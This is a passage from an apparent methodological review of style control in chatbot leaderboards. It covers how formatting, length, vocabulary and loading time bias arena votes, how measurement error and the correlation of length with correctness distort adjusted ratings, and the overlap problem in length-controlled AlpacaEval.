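Zilinskas and colleagues used one of the longest feature lists so far in their French study, which shows what style effects shorter lists leave in the ratings. Their data come from the July 2026 release of compar:IA, which holds 641,277 conversation turns. They kept French conversations in which the user chose a winner and took the last decisive vote from each. That left 137,293 votes, and 116 models had at least 100 battles each.

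The style measurements cover only the text on the screen when the user voted. In 11% of the battles the conversation continued after the vote, and measuring the whole conversation would have counted words that could not have affected the vote. The measurements also exclude the hidden reasoning that some models produce before their final answer, wherever tags marked it.

Their joint model has 13 features:

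- five counts of formatting (headers, list items, bold spans, code blocks and emojis)
- length in tokens
- three readability scores
- two measures of vocabulary variety
- mean sentence length and the share of long sentences

Each feature was the raw difference between the two answers, capped at the 1st and 99th percentiles to limit the influence of a few extreme battles, then divided by the standard deviation. Arena's coefficients come from proportional differences, so the two sets are not on the same scale.

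The table gives the change in the odds of winning for one standard deviation of each formatting feature. The first two columns use 137,113 battles without the capping, and the last column uses the 127,092 battles with all 13 measurements.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
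| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Zilinskas and colleagues also fitted the formatting-only model to the same battles as the joint model, so that a change of sample could not explain the difference. The estimated effect of bold falls from +20.4% in the formatting-only model to +11.0% in the joint model, or from about 0.19 to 0.10 in log-odds. Nearly half of the apparent effect of bold therefore came from features that the formatting-only model omits. This is the κρ term in the formula, with bold as the measured feature and length and language as the unmeasured ones.

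Vocabulary variety behaves more like tone in the running example. The moving-window measure is almost unrelated to total length in these data (a rank correlation of 0.05), so controlling for length would leave nearly all of it in the ratings. One standard deviation more variety goes with 16.8% higher odds of winning, or about 27 points, compared with 8.3% for one standard deviation of length. A model with a lead of 0.8 standard deviations in vocabulary variety would keep about 22 points.

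When the regression adjusted for all 13 features, 36 of the 116 models changed by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 19 places with adjustment for formatting alone and 48 with all 13 features. Under the same two adjustments, Mistral Small 2603 fell 24 and 35 places, while the more concise o4-mini rose 13 and 28. On the same battles, the adjusted ratings had a correlation with the raw ratings of 0.967 for formatting alone and 0.931 for all 13 features.

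Yet the extra features hardly improved predictions of individual votes. The formatting model predicted the winner in 63.5% of the battles it was fitted to. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and using the full list raised it to 64.2%. A small habit repeated in every answer affects a model's rating even when it changes few individual votes, so an operator who added features only until predictions stopped improving might have left out the ones that moved gpt-oss-120b another 29 places.

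The same data show why it matters that ρ and the coefficients come from answers by the same model. When the regression omits the columns for model identity, vocabulary variety appears to raise the odds of winning by 32.3% and bold by 29.1%, roughly two to three times the joint estimates. Preferred models tend to use more of both, so the coefficients on these features also include the effects of whatever else makes those models preferred.

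None of this shows that the 13-feature ranking is the right one. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks, adjusting for style did not bring them closer to the benchmarks.

### When the operator measures style badly

A regression can include a style feature and still control for it only partly, because the software that measures the feature makes mistakes. The French study counts formatting with pattern-matching rules and has no feature for tables. Its rule for bold matches text between pairs of asterisks, so it gives a bold word and a bold sentence the same score and misses bold written with underscores. Its rule for headers matches lines that start with one to six hash signs and a space. Many Python comments also start that way, so the rule counts them as headers unless the software removes code first.

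Random errors in measuring style make its coefficient too small. Let λ be the reliability of a measurement, meaning the share of its variation, within pairs of models, that reflects real differences in style. With only one feature, the estimated coefficient is about λγ instead of γ. The average style gap between two models, Δs̄, is hardly affected because random errors cancel over thousands of answers. Style control therefore removes only about λγΔs̄ and leaves about (1 − λ)γΔs̄ in the rating. The omitted-style formula gives the same result when u is the difference between true and measured length.

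In the running example, suppose that the measure of length had a reliability of 0.8. The true effect would then be 0.375 rather than the reported 0.30, and A's extra length would be worth 65 points. Style control would remove 52 of them and leave 13, so B's lead at equal length would be 25 points rather than 12. The relevant reliability is within pairs, and it can be low even for a measure that separates terse models from verbose ones very well. When several features are correlated, some of a noisy feature's effect also appears in the coefficients of the others, so a bad count of lists can inflate the coefficient for length.

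Measurement errors distort the ratings more when they follow a model's habits. If one developer's model bolds key phrases with underscores and the software counts only asterisks, the software misses the bold type. The model's rating then still includes the benefit of that formatting, and collecting more votes does not correct the error.

Missing measurements change which battles the regression includes. Zilinskas and colleagues excluded about 7% of their battles from the joint model because some language measure was unavailable. The measure of vocabulary variety requires at least 50 tokens, so very short answers dropped out, and the joint ranking provides little information about how models compare when they answer in a sentence. Two of the three readability formulas were designed for English, which may partly explain why readability added so little in French.

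Tone has no text pattern to match, so operators rely on a language model to judge it. The model can favour certain positions or certain models' responses. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) found that a judge's preference for one position differed significantly between the features it was comparing. Allowing for those differences moved the median score by only 1% of the spread in scores, because items appeared almost equally often in each position. Balancing positions would not protect against a judge that rates correct answers as more positive in tone than they are. Its errors would then correlate with quality, and controlling for its labels would remove some quality from the ratings.

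### Searching for the missing features

Researchers have also tried to use the votes to identify what to measure. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) gives a language model pairs of answers with the recorded preferences and has it propose principles that could explain those preferences, such as a taste for more detail. The method then groups similar principles and tests how well they account for the preferences.

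*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit built on that method, although its main results use a list of traits compiled by hand. The paper uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, across 10,000 English conversations from Arena from June to August 2024. It measures a trait's strength as the agreement beyond chance between those labels and the votes, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguished the answers. This measure runs from −1 to 1.

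Structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, as style control would lead one to expect. But making more confident statements scored 0.10, acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, and none of the leaderboard regressions described so far includes a feature for confidence. These scores treat one trait at a time and do not adjust for length or model, so they cannot supply κ. Confident answers may simply be longer or come from better models. Still, confidence is a plausible missing feature, and an operator might particularly want to remove its effect because a wrong answer can sound confident.

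The effect of such a trait can also differ between groups of voters. In another dataset, where several people judged the same pairs, verbosity scored 0.37 among non-experts and 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, so a κ estimated on one site may be wrong for another.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) instead starts from numerical representations of the answers. It studies the preferences of language-model judges using sparse autoencoders, neural networks that re-express each representation through a small number of active features. One version, which works with the differences between paired answers, produced more than four times as many clearly describable features as a standard statistical method. However, describable features were not necessarily the most predictive. In predicting the choices of one judge, GPT-5.1, methods that used the judge's choices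 to build their features had a 138% larger improvement over random guessing than the best of the other methods. A list of features that people can name may therefore miss much of what drives the choices.

The operator also has to decide which discovered features count as style. In the Arena conversations, being more factually correct scored 0.11, just above confidence. An automatic search does not separate the two, so an operator who added every discovered feature to the regression would be adjusting for correctness as well as style.

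### Do developers shift to features that nobody controls?

If a leaderboard stops rewarding length and bold type, developers who want a higher rank have a reason to work on something else, such as charm. Zilinskas and colleagues warn about this kind of incentive but could not measure its effect, and there is little direct evidence of it.

The nearest case is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025 while a different, experimental version was rated on Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the experimental version's answers, which Arena had published, with the public model's answers to the same prompts. The Arena version was more verbose in nearly every pair (a strength of 0.97) and used more bold and italics (0.96). It was also more enthusiastic (0.95), engaged more actively with the user (0.95) and used more personal pronouns (0.94). Arena's original four style features would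 capture the verbosity and the bold type, but they would capture the enthusiasm only to the extent that it correlated with them.

This shows that the version of a model entered in an arena can differ from the public one in both measured and unmeasured style. It does not show that a developer was reacting to style control. The raw ranking was still Arena's default at the time, and a developer trying to do well under style control would be unlikely to have chosen a model whose responses were so much longer and more heavily formatted.

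Findeis and colleagues also followed three model families, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, over about a year. The families became more alike in how much they compliment the user, but still differed clearly in their use of bold and italics. Style control could have contributed to that pattern, but so could user complaints about flattery or changes in training. Separating these explanations would require comparing successive models from developers who care about their Arena rank with those from developers who do not, before and after Arena made style control the default in May 2025.

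## What happens when style goes together with correctness?

Even if an operator measured every stylistic trait perfectly, style control could remove differences in quality, because the content of answers changes along with their style. In the example from Li and colleagues, a chain of thought (the written-out steps that lead to a conclusion) makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If voters choose such answers for their reasoning, longer answers will win more often, and the operator will subtract the value of good reasoning from the rating as though voters had rewarded length.

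### The quality slope

Let *q* be the content quality of an answer, in log-odds, and let Δq be the difference in content quality between A's answer and B's in one battle. With Δs for the difference in length, the log-odds that A wins are

$$\Delta q+\gamma\,\Delta s$$

Style control aims at Δq̄, A's average lead in content quality, but the regression has no column for *q*. Suppose that, among answers by the same model, content quality rises by δ for each standard deviation of length. This δ is the quality slope. In a battle with length gap Δs, the quality gap to expect is

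$$\Delta\bar q+\delta\,(\Delta s-\Delta\bar s)$$

Putting this in place of Δq and collecting terms gives

$$\big[\Delta\bar q-\delta\,\Delta\bar s\big]+(\gamma+\delta)\,\Delta s$$

The fitted length coefficient is therefore too large by δ, and the style-controlled gap is off by −δ times the average length gap between the two models. The algebra and approximations (one δ for all models, no allowance for random scatter) are the same as for unmeasured tone, but what counts as an error differs. A style-controlled rating should exclude A's average lead in tone but include its average lead in content, so the only error here is the part of the content lead that length control removes.

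In the running example, the reported coefficient is 0.30 and A's answers are 1 standard deviation longer than B's. If δ is 0.15, half of the coefficient comes from better content and half from length itself. A's extra length then accounts for 26 points of its 40-point lead, not the 52 that style control subtracts. At equal length A would lead by about 14 points, so the leaderboard is wrong to put B ahead by 12.

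The table keeps the reported coefficient at 0.30 and the raw lead at 40 points, and varies δ. Positive errors favour A.

| Quality slope δ | Effect of length itself | True gap | Error after length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.45 | B by 38 | +26 |
| 0 | 0.30 | B by 12 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | A by 14 | −26 |
| 0.30 | 0 | A by 40 | −52 |

With a δ of 0.30, voters have no taste for length at all, and the raw gap was right from the start. A negative slope arises if models ramble when they are unsure. Their long answers are then their worst, the votes lost on them pull the coefficient below the voters' real taste for length, and style control lets the wordy model off too lightly. (The order of A and B changes at a δ of about 0.07.)

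The even split shows where the error comes from. A wins 48% of battles when the answers are equally long and 63% when its own is 2 standard deviations longer. If δ is 0.15, A's content is 0.07 worse than B's in the equal-length battles, because A wrote less than it usually does relative to B and left out some of what makes its answers good. An operator who looked only at those battles would be judging A on its weaker answers. In the other battles, A's content is 0.23 better and its length adds 0.30, for the observed total of 0.53. Averaged over all the battles, A's content is 0.08 better, or 14 points.

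### Which answers determine the slope

As with tone, the slope concerns answers by the same model, so it does not matter whether wordy models are better than terse ones. Across models, wordiness and ability may be only weakly linked anyway. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) used its benchmark, *YapBench*, to measure unneeded words on prompts where a short answer is best, and found that the excess did not steadily rise or fall with a model's generation or apparent capability.

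A hard question may make every model write more and be wrong more often, but both models in a battle answer the same question, so much of this effect cancels. The length coefficient is biased when model A writes more than usual relative to model B and the content of its answer also changes. Most published correlations between length and correctness pool easy and hard questions, so they can overstate the slope that matters in an arena, which relates differences in length to differences in correctness between two answers to the same question.

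Correctness also affects δ only to the extent that voters reward it. Suppose that being correct adds 1 to the log-odds of winning. For correctness alone to produce a δ of 0.15, the chance of a correct answer would have to rise by about 15 percentage points with each standard deviation of length. That is a large increase, though completeness and useful detail could account for part of the 0.15.

Voters may miss errors. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences with expert criteria on clinical cases. Preferred answers were longer than rejected ones, and higher preference was associated with worse results on the safety-critical criteria. Huang and colleagues count a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers, but someone can read a wrong dose without recognising the error. An error that no voter notices does not lower δ, even if it would matter a great deal to a patient.

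### Three checks in the French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues ran three descriptive checks to show why the French votes cannot be used to determine how much presentation sways people by itself and how much it accompanies better answers.

Across models, the correlation between average use of bold, lists and headers and raw rating was 0.60, and it was still 0.46 after style control. This could be because voters like formatting or because better models tend to format more. The ratings come from the same votes, so they cannot serve as an independent measure of quality. The comparison is also between models, so it does not determine δ.

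They then sorted the models into three tiers by raw rating and refitted the regression within each tier. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Tier of models | Bold | Headers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | +20.3% | +10.5% | +13.8% |
| Middle | +12.2% | +1.0% | +8.8% |
| Top | +13.5% | +13.7% | −5.4% |

The coefficient on bold is largest among the weakest models. This might mean that voters rely more on presentation when the answers differ little in other ways. But it might also mean that a weak model's well-formatted answers are better than its other answers by a wider margin, in which case the coefficient varies across tiers because δ does. The coefficient on headers, however, is largest in the top tier. Even a consistent pattern would have been hard to interpret, since the tiers depend on votes.

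In the remaining check, a model's change in rating after style control had a correlation of −0.98 with its average formatting. The method nearly guarantees this result, because style control subtracts points in proportion to formatting, so the models that format most fall most. In the running example, the operator subtracts 0.30 per standard deviation of length whether that coefficient is all taste or all quality, and the correlation would be just as strong either way.

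Zilinskas and colleagues also looked at the 5.3% of battles in which the raw and the formatting-controlled ratings implied different winners. Voters chose the more formatted answer in 51.6% of these battles and the less formatted one in 40.9%. They may have preferred the formatting itself, or the more formatted answers may have been better. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating the two explanations requires an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

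### Splitting length into information and the rest

Longer answers may win votes because of something that comes with length, rather than length itself. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the prompt, and assume that quality is proportional to the sum of the two parts.

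To test this, they gave GPT-4 the 805 AlpacaEval instructions with various requests about how to answer. GPT-4 also judged the results against its own ordinary answers, so an unaltered answer would win 50% of the time. Pasting the same answer three times, which added length but no information, lowered the win rate below 50%, as did filling answers with broad, unrelated detail. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate to 65.8%, while asking for a concise one lowered it to 16.0%. Human raters gave similar win rates, 61.6% for the detailed answers and 10.8% for the concise ones.

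These results suggest that longer answers win when the extra words add information. They don't rule out a preference for length itself, because readers immediately notice when an answer repeats itself three times and may dislike that more than ordinary padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of its five AI judges preferred answers lengthened with filler, although they also recognised when a shortened answer was incomplete.

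Even knowing that length affects votes through information, an operator still has to decide what to remove. If content quality means everything that would change the vote with presentation held fixed, it includes useful information. The benefit of that information then enters the length coefficient through δ, and style control wrongly removes it from the rating.

Hu and colleagues instead treat the advantage from extra length as something to equalise. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word band. They used it to test Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. But the starting win rates differ between the benchmarks, and in log-odds, matching lengths shrinks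 the gain more, by about a third for the largest model and nearly half for the smallest. This reduction includes the effect of any useful information the longer answers added, so it is not a measure of bias.

They also criticise the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues because it gave the concise answers 35.2%, far above the 10.8% from human raters. But those raters judged the answers at their actual lengths. If people dislike brevity, a method that predicts votes at equal lengths should give a different number, so the gap alone does not show that the correction failed.

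An informative answer can also be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined AI judges of answers about images. In 32% of the original pairs, the more informative answer was the incorrect one, and the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance. If human voters behave at all similarly, they may be voting for information that sounds useful, and a positive δ would not mean that longer answers are more often true.

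Researchers who correct reward models, programs trained on human preferences to score answers, face the same choice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that penalising length uniformly can remove informative content. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction, leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, since people often want detail and sometimes explicitly ask for it.

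*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets the narrower goal that length should not change the score when correctness stays the same. It uses school mathematics questions, whose answers a researcher can shorten or lengthen without making them wrong. By that standard, some recent reward models overcorrect and penalise wordy answers. An arena could adopt the same goal for questions with known answers, but most of its prompts have no answer key.

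### Do longer answers tend to be correct?

In most recent measurements, longer answers tend to be correct less often, at least for questions with definite answers. This is the opposite of the positive slope suggested by the chain-of-thought example. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of factual questions. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and simple statistics of answer length detected them about as well as several purpose-built methods, sometimes better. *The First Token Knows* (2026) notes that wrong answers are longer and less confident. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) suggests that this may be because models, like people, become wordy when they are unsure.

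Longer texts also contain a larger share of false claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) asked a model for biographies of different lengths and checked their claims. About 94.5% of the claims were accurate at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of facts, the decline between 100 and 500 words was smaller, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

A voter might still reasonably prefer the longer biography. If the number of claims is proportional to length, the 500-word version has nearly five times as many true claims as the 100-word one and more than eight times as many false ones. A voter who wants detail and does not check it will think the longer version is better, so δ could be positive even though accuracy falls.

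*HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that describe chest X-rays and found hallucinations in 97% of the longest fifth of answers, against 35% of the second-shortest fifth. Some of this increase would occur even if each sentence were equally reliable, because an answer that lists more findings has more chances to include a false one.

The negative relationship between length and correctness is clearest in reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses were longer than correct ones for nearly every model it tested. The pattern held well below the length limit, so cut-off answers do not explain it. In chemistry, the ten best models in *MolecularIQ* (2026) also wrote more when they failed. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests reasoning about other people's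 beliefs, errors clustered among extremely long responses, especially on the hardest of its three benchmarks.

Differences in problem difficulty could produce all of these results. *Re²* (2026) controls for this by collecting 128 responses to each problem, and finds that longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy even within a single problem. The researchers trace this to bad starts, which lead to long attempts that seldom recover. The within-problem result is stronger evidence for a negative slope, because it compares responses to the same question, as in a battle between two models.

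However, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) reports no clear correlation between reasoning length and accuracy across areas of mathematics.

Models also differ in how their accuracy changes with solution length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's solutions to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 solved 93% of problems in its best group, where solutions were shorter than average, and only 44% in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 84% in its longest group, a few points below its peak.

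A leaderboard with one shared length coefficient cannot reflect such differences. That coefficient includes roughly the average slope across the arena, and the operator applies it to every model in proportion to the length of its answers. If δ is positive on average, a wordy model loses too many points even when its own long answers are its worst. The rating should show the model's average content lead over a rival, but the adjustment removes part of that lead based on how other models' content varies with length.

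Much of the text counted in the reasoning studies is working that a model produces before its final answer, and arena voters often do not see this working. In 2024, the steps in Li and colleagues' example were part of the visible answer. A reasoning model can now do the same work out of sight and present a short result, so the better answer can be the shorter one. The quality slope may therefore have changed since Arena first estimated its coefficients, and slopes measured on hidden reasoning are a poor guide to the slope's current value.

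The kind of extra text seems to matter more than the amount. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares three models that answer questions about images. One was trained on data chosen to make it concise. Another wrote two to three times as much as the concise model without structuring it as reasoning, and was less accurate on every type of task, by 2.6 to 54.9 percentage points. The third reasoned at length and did better than the concise model on some tasks, but its advantage was smaller in the larger versions. The study compares different models, so it does not measure δ, and it comes from the company that built the concise model. Still, the results fit the idea that written-out reasoning is the kind of extra text most likely to improve an answer.

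Asking a model to be brief can even make it more accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that large models gained 26 percentage points in accuracy when told to answer briefly, on the 7.7% of problems where they had done worse than small models. Because these problems were picked for the large models' poor results, they left more room for improvement than usual, and some of the gain may be due to chance.

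The sign of δ is uncertain for an arena as a whole, because a pooled coefficient mixes different kinds of prompts. δ is probably negative for factual questions on which models give long, unfocused answers when they can't answer correctly, and probably positive for prompts where users want a full explanation, a thorough plan or visible working.

There is less evidence about formatting, which has its own slope. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on factual questions whose answers are lists. When GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned first, their factual accuracy improved, but they produced perfectly formatted lists less often. Such a trade-off would give formatting a negative slope in an arena only if a single leaderboard entry sometimes reasons and sometimes doesn't, because separate entries for the two modes would have separate strengths.

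Among the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text went with 39% higher odds of winning on requests for advice, 35% on summaries and 28% on code. On translations the estimate was 12% lower odds, though its interval included zero. Bold text can help a reader find the main point of a summary but does little for a translated sentence, so part of the coefficient may reflect usefulness. But the task labels are rough, and people might simply like bold text more in some settings than in others.

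### SEAL Showdown and the value of waiting

SEAL Showdown is unusual because Scale AI controls for loading time, which is not part of the answer. People use Scale AI's chat application with a model of their choice. The application occasionally offers a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, their current model and an opponent answer side by side without names, and both answers appear on the screen as the models produce them. The user picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The application then reveals the names, continues the conversation from the winning answer and encourages the user to switch to the winner. After a tie, it continues from the current model's answer.

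Contributors in more than 100 countries take part without pay in exchange for free access to the models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Most vote only a few times, and people with fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of the total. Coding makes up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning 4.0%, and most prompts need no more than school or undergraduate knowledge.

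Each battle includes a model the user had chosen, so popular models would dominate if Scale AI drew battles at random from its traffic. Scale AI instead prioritizes pairs with few votes or uncertain results, and waits until someone is using one of the two models. Its regression also includes an indicator for the model in use, to control for any advantage from being part of the conversation.

Scale AI fitted the regression with each of its three style features (tokens, Markdown elements and loading time) alone, and then with all three together. A model's rank is one plus the number of higher-rated models whose confidence intervals do not overlap its own, so ties are common.

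| Model | Raw | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
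| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell furthest when Scale AI controlled for length. Scale AI takes this as a sign that their popularity came partly from users' bias towards longer responses. That interpretation requires a quality slope of zero. If the models on Showdown tend to give more complete answers when they write more, the correction took too many points from Gemini.

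Controlling for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had noticed that o3 and o4-mini did not consistently return Markdown through OpenAI's API, and it used their output unchanged. The missing formatting looks like a technical quirk with little connection to content, so the case for adjusting is unusually strong. But the size of the adjustment depends on a coefficient estimated from all the models. If other models' better-formatted answers also have better content, the adjustment raises o3's rating by more than the missing formatting lowered it.

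The loading-time coefficient was positive, so the slower answer tended to win when the other features were equal. Controlling for loading time moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh and the ordinary version from second to fourth. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but adds that unobserved confounders could explain the result.

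Experiments give some support to the idea that users value the wait. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) used one underlying model for all the answers. According to the summary of the ratings in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people who waited 2 seconds found the answers less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did, and less useful than those who waited 9 seconds did. Waiting 20 seconds brought no gain over 9 and frustrated some participants.

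*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports the opposite result. Slower virtual characters seemed less competent, and 31 of 54 participants preferred those that replied within 1.5 seconds. People probably experience a pause differently when talking with a character than when looking at two columns of text, so the first experiment is closer to Showdown. But participants in that experiment rated answers rather than choosing between a fast one and a slow one on the same screen.

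The coefficient could also be positive if voters were indifferent to waiting. In battles between thinking and ordinary versions of Claude, Scale AI found that thinking helped on difficult prompts and made little difference on easy ones. If a model also thinks for longer on difficult prompts, its slowest answers are those where it gains most over its rival. Loading time then has a positive quality slope, and controlling for it lowers thinking models' ratings by discounting improvements that came from thinking. However, the studies of reasoning length suggest that very long thinking often accompanies failure, which would lower the slope. Those studies used mathematics and other problems with definite answers, which few Showdown prompts resemble.

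In Scale AI's later comparison of GPT-5 at different levels of effort, higher effort meant a lower rank, even in the raw ratings. This makes it less plausible that voters simply prefer slow answers. If they did, and the extra thinking also improved the answers, the high-effort version should have ranked first. Either something else about its answers put voters off, or the waits had become too long for the positive coefficient to hold.

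## Do the data show how each model would fare with a different style?

To predict how a verbose model would do at equal length, an operator needs battles in which the model's answers were about as long as its rival's. This requirement is called the overlap condition, and operators can check it in the answers they already have. If there are no such battles, the operator has to extrapolate from battles at other lengths, assuming that their pattern continues.

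### Two arenas with the same average gap

In the running example's even split, the two answers are equally long in half of the battles, and A's is 2 standard deviations longer in the other half. Counting only the equal-length votes puts B ahead by 12 points.

Suppose that A's answer is 0.5 standard deviations longer than B's in half of the battles and 1.5 longer in the rest, so the average gap is still 1. A wins about 52% of the battles with the smaller gap and 59% of those with the larger one, or 0.08 and 0.38 in log-odds. A straight line through those two values reaches −0.07 at equal length, which again puts B ahead by 12 points. But A never wrote an answer as short as B's, so this result is an extrapolation, and two other assumptions fit the votes equally well. If voters ignore length differences below half a standard deviation, A would lead by 14 points at equal length. If they are twice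 as sensitive to differences in that range, B would lead by 38.

Extrapolation also costs precision, even when the line really is straight. Let *n* be the number of battles between A and B, Δs̄ the average length gap, and *v* the variance of that gap from battle to battle. If the operator estimates the length coefficient from these battles alone, the resulting gap between the models is about as precise as a direct count of

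$$\frac{n}{1+\Delta\bar s^{2}/v}$$

battles at equal length. The table applies this to 1,000 battles.

| A's extra length (standard deviations) | Battles at equal length | Equivalent equal-length battles | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in half, 2 in half | 500 | 500 | ±30 points |
| 0.5 in half, 1.5 in half | 0 | 200 | ±48 points |
| 0.8 in half, 1.2 in half | 0 | 38 | ±110 points |
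| 1 in every battle | 0 | 0 | no limit |

The two models' answers don't have to be exactly the same length. If A's answer is sometimes longer than B's by some amount and sometimes shorter by the same amount, the effects of length cancel in the average log-odds, as long as voters respond to extra length in the same way for both models.

Lengths have to overlap within battles, and a wide range of lengths across the arena does not guarantee this. The middle half of the French answers that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, for example, ran from 380 to 1,138 tokens. Suppose A writes 300 words for a summary and 900 for advice, while B writes 100 and 300. Both models sometimes write 300 words, but never for the same prompt. Lengths can also overlap for summaries but not for advice, in which case A's record at equal length is weak evidence about its advice.

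Differences of this size occur between current models. On legal research tasks, *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that answers averaged about 350 words for GPT-5.4-mini, 990 for GPT-5.5 and 2,320 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gaps are probably smaller on ordinary chat prompts, and averages do not show how often two models' answers are similar in length.

### The criticism of AlpacaEval

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object that length-controlled AlpacaEval does not check for overlap. It estimates how a model would do at the baseline's length even if the model never wrote answers of that length. They argue that no accurate estimate is possible if a model's answers are consistently longer than the baseline's.

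D'Oosterlinck and colleagues came to this after training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in twenty different ways and testing the results on AlpacaEval and two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. One model, trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers, gained 6.99 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but its best gains on the two versions of MixEval-Hard were only 2.45 and 5.05 points. Its answers had also grown by 1,883 characters on average. They suggest that a lack of overlap may have made the AlpacaEval score inaccurate.

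This case is only suggestive. The 1,883 characters are the increase over the original Llama model, not over AlpacaEval's baseline, whose answers average 2,049 characters in Dubois and colleagues' results. Imitating a stronger model might also do more for how well answers read than for their correctness. That would explain the different gains even if overlap held.

In the same experiments, a model trained on the same data by another method wrote answers 10,001 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled score rose by 1.87 points, although its best result on one version of MixEval-Hard was 6.50 points below the original model's. A third model's answers grew by 12,669 characters, and its length-controlled score fell by 22.29 points. A few extremely long answers could account for much of these average increases. Still, a win rate "at the baseline's length" means little for a model that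 rarely writes answers that short, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, so it depends on overlap within that model's own 805 comparisons. It also compresses large length differences. If nearly all of a model's answers are several standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the compressed difference is almost constant, and the regression cannot separate its effect from the model's strength. Because large length coefficients are penalized, the fit then attributes most of the advantage to strength, and the model's verbosity would still raise a score that is supposed to exclude it.

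### Producing the missing answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when overlap is missing. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) uses a related procedure that adds a length limit to the instructions. A model that exceeds the limit automatically loses to a baseline answer that respects it. If the model complies, a language-model judge compares the two answers without seeing the limit. This yields votes on short answers from verbose models, but the score also depends on how often the model follows the limit, and a compliant answer can still be much shorter than the baseline's.

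Prompting can change more than length. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) tested instructions for 12 style features and found that they also shifted features they did not target, such as politeness and engagement. Hakim's results, described earlier, suggest that an instruction to be brief can also affect accuracy. An operator who adds prompted answers to the regression therefore has to assume that A's content quality is the same with and without the instructions.

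Hu and colleagues change the reference answer instead of prompting the tested model. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a GPT-4 reference in the same 200-word length band. On three sets of GPT-4 answers, win rates from human raters and the GPT-4 judge differed by less than 1.2 percentage points.

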